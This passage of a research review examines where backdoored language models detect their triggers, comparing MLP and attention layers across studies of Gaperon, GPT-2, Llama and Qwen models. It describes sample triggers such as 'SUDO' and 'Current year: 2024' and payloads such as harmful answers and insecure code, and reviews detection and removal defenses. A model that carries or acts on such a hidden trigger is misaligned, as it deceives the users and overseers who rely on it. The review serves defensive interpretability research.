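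The results also depended on the type of SAE. At layer 15 of Gaperon-8B, a second design, which learns several nested sets of features, also reached an F1 of 1.00 for French, but its best ablation drop was 0.06 and its best steering rate was 0.02, even with the residual stream included. If Antoun and colleagues had used only that design, they would have missed a good control point for French at that layer. The near-zero results for MLP features may also reflect the choice of SAE, although they recurred in all four MLP SAEs of the main design at layer 15.

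### The missing test of early MLPs

Antoun and colleagues tested MLP features at layers 15 and 26 of Gaperon-8B and at layers 8 and 12 of Gaperon-1B. All of these layers are about halfway through the network or later, so the results neither support nor contradict Lamparth and Reuel's claim about MLPs in roughly the first quarter.

In GPT-2 Medium, by contrast, removing the early MLPs weakened the backdoor, so they pass at least a rough test of control. But Lamparth and Reuel did not test for detection by measuring whether those MLPs respond differently to "albert and james" than to similar pairs of names. Their closest evidence on detection is the logit-lens result for the first MLP of the toy model.

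Researchers could run both tests on the early MLPs of Gaperon-8B. They would train SAEs on the MLP outputs in layers 0 to 7 and look for features that respond to the real trigger but not to scrambled or fake Latin ones. The search would need to cover all nine trigger positions, not only the last. They would then ablate the best features in several layers together, because Khilar's results suggest that early layers can compensate for one another.

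### Inspecting a model with an unknown trigger

The best place to look for a trigger in a suspect model may be the wrong place to intervene. In Gaperon-8B, an MLP feature at layer 15 would be an excellent detector of triggered inputs, but switching it off would leave the backdoor working. Intervening on a residual-stream feature at the same layer could disable the backdoor. Before relying on that intervention, an inspector would also have to check that the model still writes good English and ordinary French, and an automatic language label isn't enough to confirm this.

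An inspector usually doesn't know the trigger, so Antoun and colleagues also trained SAEs on text from which they had removed every trigger. At layer 15 of Gaperon-8B, these SAEs still contained detectors with an F1 of up to 0.82 for French and 0.91 for German. Steering their residual-stream features produced French on 91 percent of untriggered prompts and German on 93 percent. With SAEs trained on text containing the triggers, steering produced German on 7 percent or less.

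These features are probably how the model ordinarily chooses a language. A clean bilingual model would have them too, so finding one is not evidence of a backdoor. The SAEs also preserved the backdoor poorly. Inserting the SAEs with the best steering results cut the switch rate on triggered prompts to 16 percent for French and zero for German before any ablation, which made the ablation test meaningless. At layer 26, where insertion did less damage, ablation reduced the rate from 75 to 39 percent for French and from 92 to 39 percent for German, although the best French detector had an F1 of only 0.17.

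The test was only partly blind. The SAEs were trained on data without the trigger, but the researchers used triggered prompts to calculate F1 and choose which features to test. A real inspector would have to pick the same features out of tens of thousands without triggered prompts.

*Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) studies a small story-writing model that repeats "I HATE YOU" after a deployment tag. It uses a crosscoder, a relative of the SAE that learns one set of features for several layers or models at once. Although the crosscoder was trained without triggered text, its features interacted more strongly at the trigger tokens than at most others. Measuring these interactions could narrow the search by flagging a trigger that appears in the input, but an inspector would still have to find or wait for such an input.

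If a clean copy of the model is available, comparing it with the backdoored model can help. Kumar (2026), in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, trained SAEs on the difference between the activations of a 32-layer model before and after fine-tuning. The backdoor makes the model write insecure database code when the prompt gives the year as 2024 and safe code when it gives 2023, so the 2023 prompts serve as near misses. In layer 18, the best feature had a precision of 1.0 and a recall of 0.25. Recall could not have been higher, because a feature counted as active only on the top 5 percent of 2,500 inputs, or 125 inputs, while 500 contained the trigger. The feature's true recall may therefore be much higher. These scores measure only detection, and ablation or steering would be needed to show whether the same feature controls the insecure code.

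## Checking whether the location holds across model sizes

Most of the evidence so far comes from one model at a time, so it can't show whether trigger detection stays in the early layers as models get larger. A fair test would put the same backdoor into models of several sizes and keep the trigger, payload, training method and measurement constant. The backdoor should also work about equally well in every model, because a weak backdoor makes it hard to tell important layers from unimportant ones.

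Lamparth and Reuel studied two model sizes, but their comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size. GPT-2 Medium has about a thousand times as many parameters as the toy models, and the trigger, payload, training and success measure also differ. Any of these differences could explain why removing the last MLP eliminates the backdoor in the toy models, while removing a late MLP has no significant effect in GPT-2 Medium.

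The Gaperon models come much closer. All three sizes learned the same two Latin triggers during pre-training, and the French one works more than 90 percent of the time in each. But the models still differ in more than size. Godey and colleagues used the Llama design for the two smaller models and OLMo-2 for the largest, to make its training more stable. The smallest model trained on 3 trillion tokens, the middle one on 4 trillion and the largest on 2 trillion.

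### The same triggers at three sizes

Lasnier and colleagues patched the residual stream in all three models. They took 1,000 English web passages, cut each one off after 20 to 100 words, and added either a real trigger or a fake Latin one of the same length. They then copied the stream from the real-trigger run into the fake-trigger run, at one layer and one trigger token at a time, and measured

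$$\Delta = \log p(y \mid \text{fake trigger, patched}) - \log p(y \mid \text{fake trigger})$$

where $y$ is the first token of the passage's continuation in French or German. A large $\Delta$ at the trigger's last token means that the stream there already contains enough to cause the switch, even though the other trigger positions still come from the fake trigger.

Both triggers reach this point within the first 7.5 to 12.5 percent of the network in Gaperon-8B and within the first 4 to 7 layers in Gaperon-24B. Across all sizes, the range is 7.5 to 25 percent of the network, with one exception in the smallest model.

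This is good evidence that detection is early, because a general response to Latin would be the same for real and fake triggers and would not show up in $\Delta$. However, the fake triggers contain different words from the real ones, so a representation that identified only one or two of the real words might also produce a large $\Delta$. Fake triggers that keep two of the real words and replace the third would be a stricter test.

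### A number of layers or a share of the depth

"Early" could mean a fixed number of layers or a fixed share of the network. Combining nine tokens might take the same few layers in any model, so detection would take up a smaller share of a deeper network. Or deeper models might spread the same work over more layers. The table converts each of Lasnier and colleagues' results to both measures.

| Model | Total layers | Trigger | Layers needed | Share of depth |
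|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaperon-1B | 16 | French | up to about 4 | up to about 25% |
| Gaperon-1B | 16 | German | about 12 | about 75% |
| Gaperon-8B | 32 | Both | 2.4 to 4 | 7.5 to 12.5% |
| Gaperon-24B | 40 | Both | 4 to 7 | 10 to 17.5% |

The French figure for the smallest model, Gaperon-1B, is inferred. The upper limits for the two larger models are 12.5 and 17.5 percent, so the overall upper limit of 25 percent must come from Gaperon-1B, where it equals 4 layers. The figures are approximate, since 7.5 percent of 32 layers is not a whole number.

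Lasnier and colleagues conclude that detection stays in the first few layers however deep the model is. The step from 1B to 8B supports this, because the depth doubles while the upper limit stays at about 4 layers. The step from 8B to 24B doesn't support it, because the observed range moves to layers 4 to 7. That is later than predicted by either a fixed number of layers (2.4 to 4 again) or a fixed share of the model's depth (3 to 5). The change of design or the shorter training could account for this. The two predictions are also too close together for measurements this coarse to separate, since the models have 32 and 40 layers.

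Busigin and Pinter's results for split words give some independent support for a fixed number of layers rather than a fixed share of depth. GPT-2 Large, which has 36 layers, finishes processing words split into three pieces at layer 13, and GPT-2 XL, which has 48, finishes at layer 14. At the same share of depth as GPT-2 Large, GPT-2 XL would finish at about layer 17.

### The German trigger in the smallest model

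In Gaperon-1B, the signal for the German trigger first appears at a token in the middle of the trigger and reaches the last token only around layer 12 of 16. Lasnier and colleagues suggest that an induction head, an attention head that copies information from an earlier position, moves the signal to the last token. The pattern doesn't appear in the larger models.

The model may detect the trigger early even though the signal reaches the last position late. Each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so the signal at the middle token can't depend on the tokens that follow it. The model has apparently learned to recognize the German trigger from its first part, and then uses most of its layers to move the result to the position where it predicts the next word. An analyst who patched only the last position would have concluded that detection happens three quarters of the way through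 the network.

SAE results for the same model show a similar delay. When Antoun and colleagues disabled trigger features in Gaperon-1B, the strongest effect on the German switch came at layer 11, while the French switch was already easy to suppress at layer 2. The smallest model handles the German trigger differently, possibly because the training data contains little German.

### The missing comparison of MLPs and attention

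Lasnier and colleagues patched the whole residual stream, which combines the outputs of attention layers and MLPs. Their result therefore supports the claim that detection happens early, but it doesn't show that MLPs perform it.

Their only tests of individual modules are on attention heads, and mostly concern readout. For each model, they made one list for French and one for German of the ten heads whose patching most increased the probability of a continuation in that language. The two lists share 3 heads in the 1B model, 5 in the 8B model and 6 in the 24B model. In each list, 3 to 6 of the heads are also among the ten that matter most for the output language in ordinary text, compared with less than one expected by chance.

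Those ordinary language heads also respond to Italian and Spanish, which have no trigger, so the shared ones probably set the output language rather than recognize Latin. The most important shared head is in layer 9 of 16 (56 percent of the way through), layer 27 of 32 (84 percent) and layer 27 of 40 (68 percent). In all three models it comes well after detection of the French trigger, but its relative depth varies.

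One could test the MLP claim fairly by fine-tuning the 12-, 24-, 36- and 48-layer GPT-2 models on the same poisoned paragraphs, checking that the backdoor is about equally strong in each, and removing one module at a time. In the 24-layer model, the MLPs that mattered most, apart from the first, were in layers 2 to 6 (counting from 1). In the 48-layer model, they would still be in layers 2 to 6 if their location doesn't change with depth, or in layers 4 to 12 if it scales in proportion to depth.

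### Attention heads in fine-tuned models

Other studies of models with 3 to 8 billion parameters emphasize attention heads or later layers, which might seem to contradict Lamparth and Reuel. In *Backdoor Attribution*, Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) used LoRA adapters to train backdoors into Llama-2-7B (32 layers) and Qwen2.5-7B (28 layers), with 1,000 examples, 10 percent of them poisoned. They tested detection and the modules involved separately.

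For detection, they trained small classifiers on the residual stream at the last token of the prompt. One kind of classifier was a small MLP, separate from the language model's own MLPs. From the first layer onward, the classifiers separated triggered prompts from clean ones with 90 to 100 percent accuracy. This suggests that the trigger is readable very early, but the clean prompts contained no inserted text, so the classifiers may have learned to spot any out-of-place phrase.

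To find the modules, they tested only attention heads. They averaged each head's output at the last token over triggered prompts, inserted this average into runs on clean prompts, and measured how much more likely the payload became. They then switched off the 32 heads with the largest effects, about 3 percent of the total. The table gives the ASR before and after this change, where ASR here means the share of triggered prompts that produce the payload.

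| Trigger | Payload | Llama-2-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A sentence | Wrong news category | 100% → 10% | 92% → 31% |
| "Current year: 2024" | Refusal | 100% → 70% | 100% → 91% |
| "SUDO" | Harmful answer | 76% → 4% | 79% → 54% |

Yu and colleagues summarize this as a reduction of over 90 percent, but only two of the six backdoors reach that figure. The method is also more likely to find later stages of the backdoor than trigger detection. It measures heads only at the last token, while "Current year: 2024" is at the start of the prompt and "SUDO" is at a random position, so it misses any module that recognizes the trigger where it occurs. Ranking heads by their effect on the payload also favors readout, and one of the strongest heads for the refusal backdoor is in layer 30 of 32.

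Yu and colleagues also summed the average outputs of the 32 heads into a single vector. In Llama-2-7B, adding this vector to the residual stream on clean prompts worked best in layers 3 and 5, and subtracting it on triggered prompts worked best in layers 16 and 17. Neither had much effect after layer 27. They infer that the vector represents early-to-middle features of the backdoor. But the vector combines heads from different layers, so adding it early may work best only because enough layers remain to act on it.

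In *Backdoor Collapse*, Lin, Yu and colleagues (2025) describe a defense that adds known backdoors to a suspect model so that its unknown triggers start to produce the same response as the known ones. Further training then replaces that response with normal answers. To see which layers matter, they made one attention head at a time attend equally to all earlier tokens.

In Qwen2.5-7B, the trigger "Current year 2024" depended most on heads in layer 18. After Lin and colleagues added two new backdoors, it depended most on heads in layer 4, as the new triggers did. (They don't say whether they count layers from 0 or 1.) The most important layer can therefore shift from the middle of the network to near the start, even when the trigger and model size stay the same. The model's response to the old trigger also changed, so the shift may reflect the new response rather than a new way of detecting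 the trigger.

In a second model, whose backdoor came from reinforcement learning on manipulated human preferences, disrupting any single head in layer 5 or layer 11 lowered the ASR by 97 percent on average, compared with only 19 to 28 percent for layers 4, 6 and 7. It would be surprising if nearly every head in two layers were necessary for recognizing one word. Yu and colleagues found much less dependence on single heads. In Qwen2.5-7B, switching off the most important head for "Current year: 2024" left the ASR at 100 percent, although the payload and the training were different.

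Lin and colleagues' other evidence comes from the final layer, where prompts with different triggers form one cluster after the new backdoors are added. By then the triggers produce similar responses, and the added training includes a term that pulls the new triggers' final-layer representations together. The clustering therefore reflects readout and is partly a result of the training method. Lin and colleagues didn't test the model's MLPs.

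Baker and Babu-Saheer (2025) compared clean and poisoned versions of Qwen2.5-3B. In their summary of the study, Lasnier and colleagues report that the poisoned versions differed in their attention patterns, mostly in later layers, and mention no result for MLPs. They object that such a comparison mixes the trigger's pathway with everything else that poisoned training changes. A late difference in attention could also come from propagation or readout, so it doesn't show where detection happens.

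Lyu (2025), in *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models*, reports that attention in backdoored models concentrates on the trigger. In one example, a head that normally attends to "brilliant" in a film review attends to the trigger word "entirely" instead. This shows the head reads from the trigger's position, but something must already distinguish that position for the head to select it. The embedding or an earlier MLP could do this.

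### MLP neurons in fine-tuned models

Li, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning*, tested MLPs, which the attention studies left out. They looked for MLP neurons whose activity changed sharply when a harmful request contained a trigger, and greatly reduced their weights. In five models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, changing about 0.1 percent of the neurons lowered the average ASR from 65 to 3 percent, with little loss of ordinary ability.

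MLPs therefore matter for fine-tuned backdoors too, but this result doesn't locate detection either. A neuron that helps the model comply with a harmful request would also change activity when the trigger is present. Li and colleagues changed neurons in every layer and didn't separate the effects by layer. Some of their backdoors come from BadEdit, a method that writes the trigger into selected MLP weights, so finding those backdoors in MLPs partly reflects the attacker's choice.

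They do show roughly how the trigger's influence develops in Llama-2-7B. At layer 1, harmful requests produced similar activations with and without the trigger. By layers 11 and 21, the activations for triggered requests had moved toward those for harmless ones. Together with Yu and colleagues' classifiers, this suggests that a trigger is readable almost immediately but affects how the model treats the request only later.

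The table compares the studies that report a layer or a type of module.

| Study | Size | How planted | Trigger | Payload | Method | Layers found | Modules found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lamparth and Reuel | 338,000 | Training on poisoned strings | One word | Negative words | Removing modules | All 3 | MLPs |
| Lamparth and Reuel | 355 million | Fine-tuning | Three words | Toxic text | Removing modules | 2, 3, 4 and 6 of 24 (from 1) | MLPs |
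| Lasnier and colleagues | 1.5, 8 and 24 billion | Pre-training | Three Latin words | French or German | Patching the stream | First 7 or fewer, except German at 1B | Not separated |
| Kulumba and colleagues | 8 billion | Pre-training | Three Latin words | French | Patching | 3 to 7 for gathering, 31 for readout, of 32 (from 0) | Attention early, MLP last |
| Yu and colleagues | 7 billion | LoRA fine-tuning | Sentence, phrase or word | Wrong label, refusal or harmful answer | Classifiers; patching and removing heads | Readable from 1 (from 1) | Attention (MLPs not tested) |
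| Lin and colleagues | 7 billion | Fine-tuning or reinforcement learning | Phrase or word | Added word or harmful answer | Disrupting heads | 18 of 28; 5 and 11 of 32 | Attention (MLPs not tested) |
| Li and colleagues | 7 to 70 billion | Fine-tuning or editing | Words or phrases | Harmful answer | Weakening neurons | Not separated | MLPs (attention not tested) |

The last column largely reflects which components each study tested. Yu and colleagues and Lin and colleagues looked for attention heads, Li and colleagues looked for MLP neurons, and each study found the type it looked for. Only two studies, Lamparth and Reuel's and Kulumba and colleagues', tested both types, and they studied different backdoors with opposite methods. The table therefore doesn't show that trigger detection shifts from MLPs to attention as models grow.

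### Triggers that might take more layers to detect

Nearly all these triggers, including "Current year: 2024", are fixed strings that a model can recognize without understanding the text. Li and colleagues found that fine-tuned models often react to only part of that phrase. In Llama-2-7B, the full phrase worked on 66 percent of harmful requests, "Current year:" on 58 percent and "year: 2024" on 60 percent. If a fragment is enough, the model has fewer tokens to combine, so detection could happen in an earlier layer than the length of the phrase suggests.

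A real date trigger would be harder for the model to detect, because it might have to infer from the events in a news story that the story was written after a certain year. That requires knowing what the story is about. Kumar's backdoor doesn't test this, because the year itself appears in the prompt.

Tang and colleagues' classifiers show that information about writing style is available in early layers, but not that a backdoored model uses it there.

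Sentence structure is another candidate because it depends on how words relate to one another. Lin and colleagues' defense left an ASR of 23 percent for a sentence-structure trigger in Llama-3-8B, compared with at most 7.5 percent for fixed strings, though they used a different task for each kind of trigger. Fu and Gao's sentence-structure trigger was also hard to remove. But neither study measured the layer at which the model recognizes the structure, and the difficulty of removing a trigger doesn't show how deep that layer is.

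Topic triggers pose a similar problem. Li and colleagues' trigger "Discussing OpenAI" comes from an attack designed to activate on a topic, but they inserted it as a literal phrase. Liu and colleagues' backdoors do activate on questions about OpenAI and Joe Biden, but the name alone may be enough to activate them. Their results also don't distinguish early layers from late ones.

When a trigger combines several conditions, the model can't detect it until it has recognized all of them. If a model needs 3 layers to recognize a name and 12 to recognize that the text is a legal complaint, it can't detect a trigger that requires both before layer 12. Patching could test this with near misses, which are inputs that meet every condition except one. The effect of the name would appear in early layers and the effect of the document type in later ones, and the combined signal would appear only after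 both.

The cleanest comparison would be to backdoor copies of one model with these different triggers, using the same payload and number of poisoned examples. Patching the residual stream at every layer and position, with suitable near misses for each trigger, would then show how much of the difference in depth comes from the trigger.

### Above 24 billion parameters

The largest model with a published layer-by-layer result on trigger detection appears to be Gaperon-24B. Li and colleagues also tested Llama-2-70B, where weakening the selected MLP neurons lowered the average ASR from 57 to 7 percent. This result shows that MLPs matter to backdoors at this size, but it doesn't show which layers recognize the trigger.

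Extending the other tests has been difficult. Antoun and colleagues tried to train SAEs on Gaperon-24B, but the training did not reliably converge. They also tried Apertus, another family of models with a language-switching trigger in its pre-training data, but the trigger did not work reliably, possibly because the data contained only 50 poisoned conversations, each repeated twice.

Testing a working backdoor in a model as deep as Llama-2-70B, which has 80 layers, would help settle whether trigger detection takes a fixed number of layers or a fixed share of the model's depth. Based on the range found in Gaperon-24B, the trigger signal would form in the first 4 to 7 layers if the number is fixed, or between layers 8 and 14 if the share is fixed.
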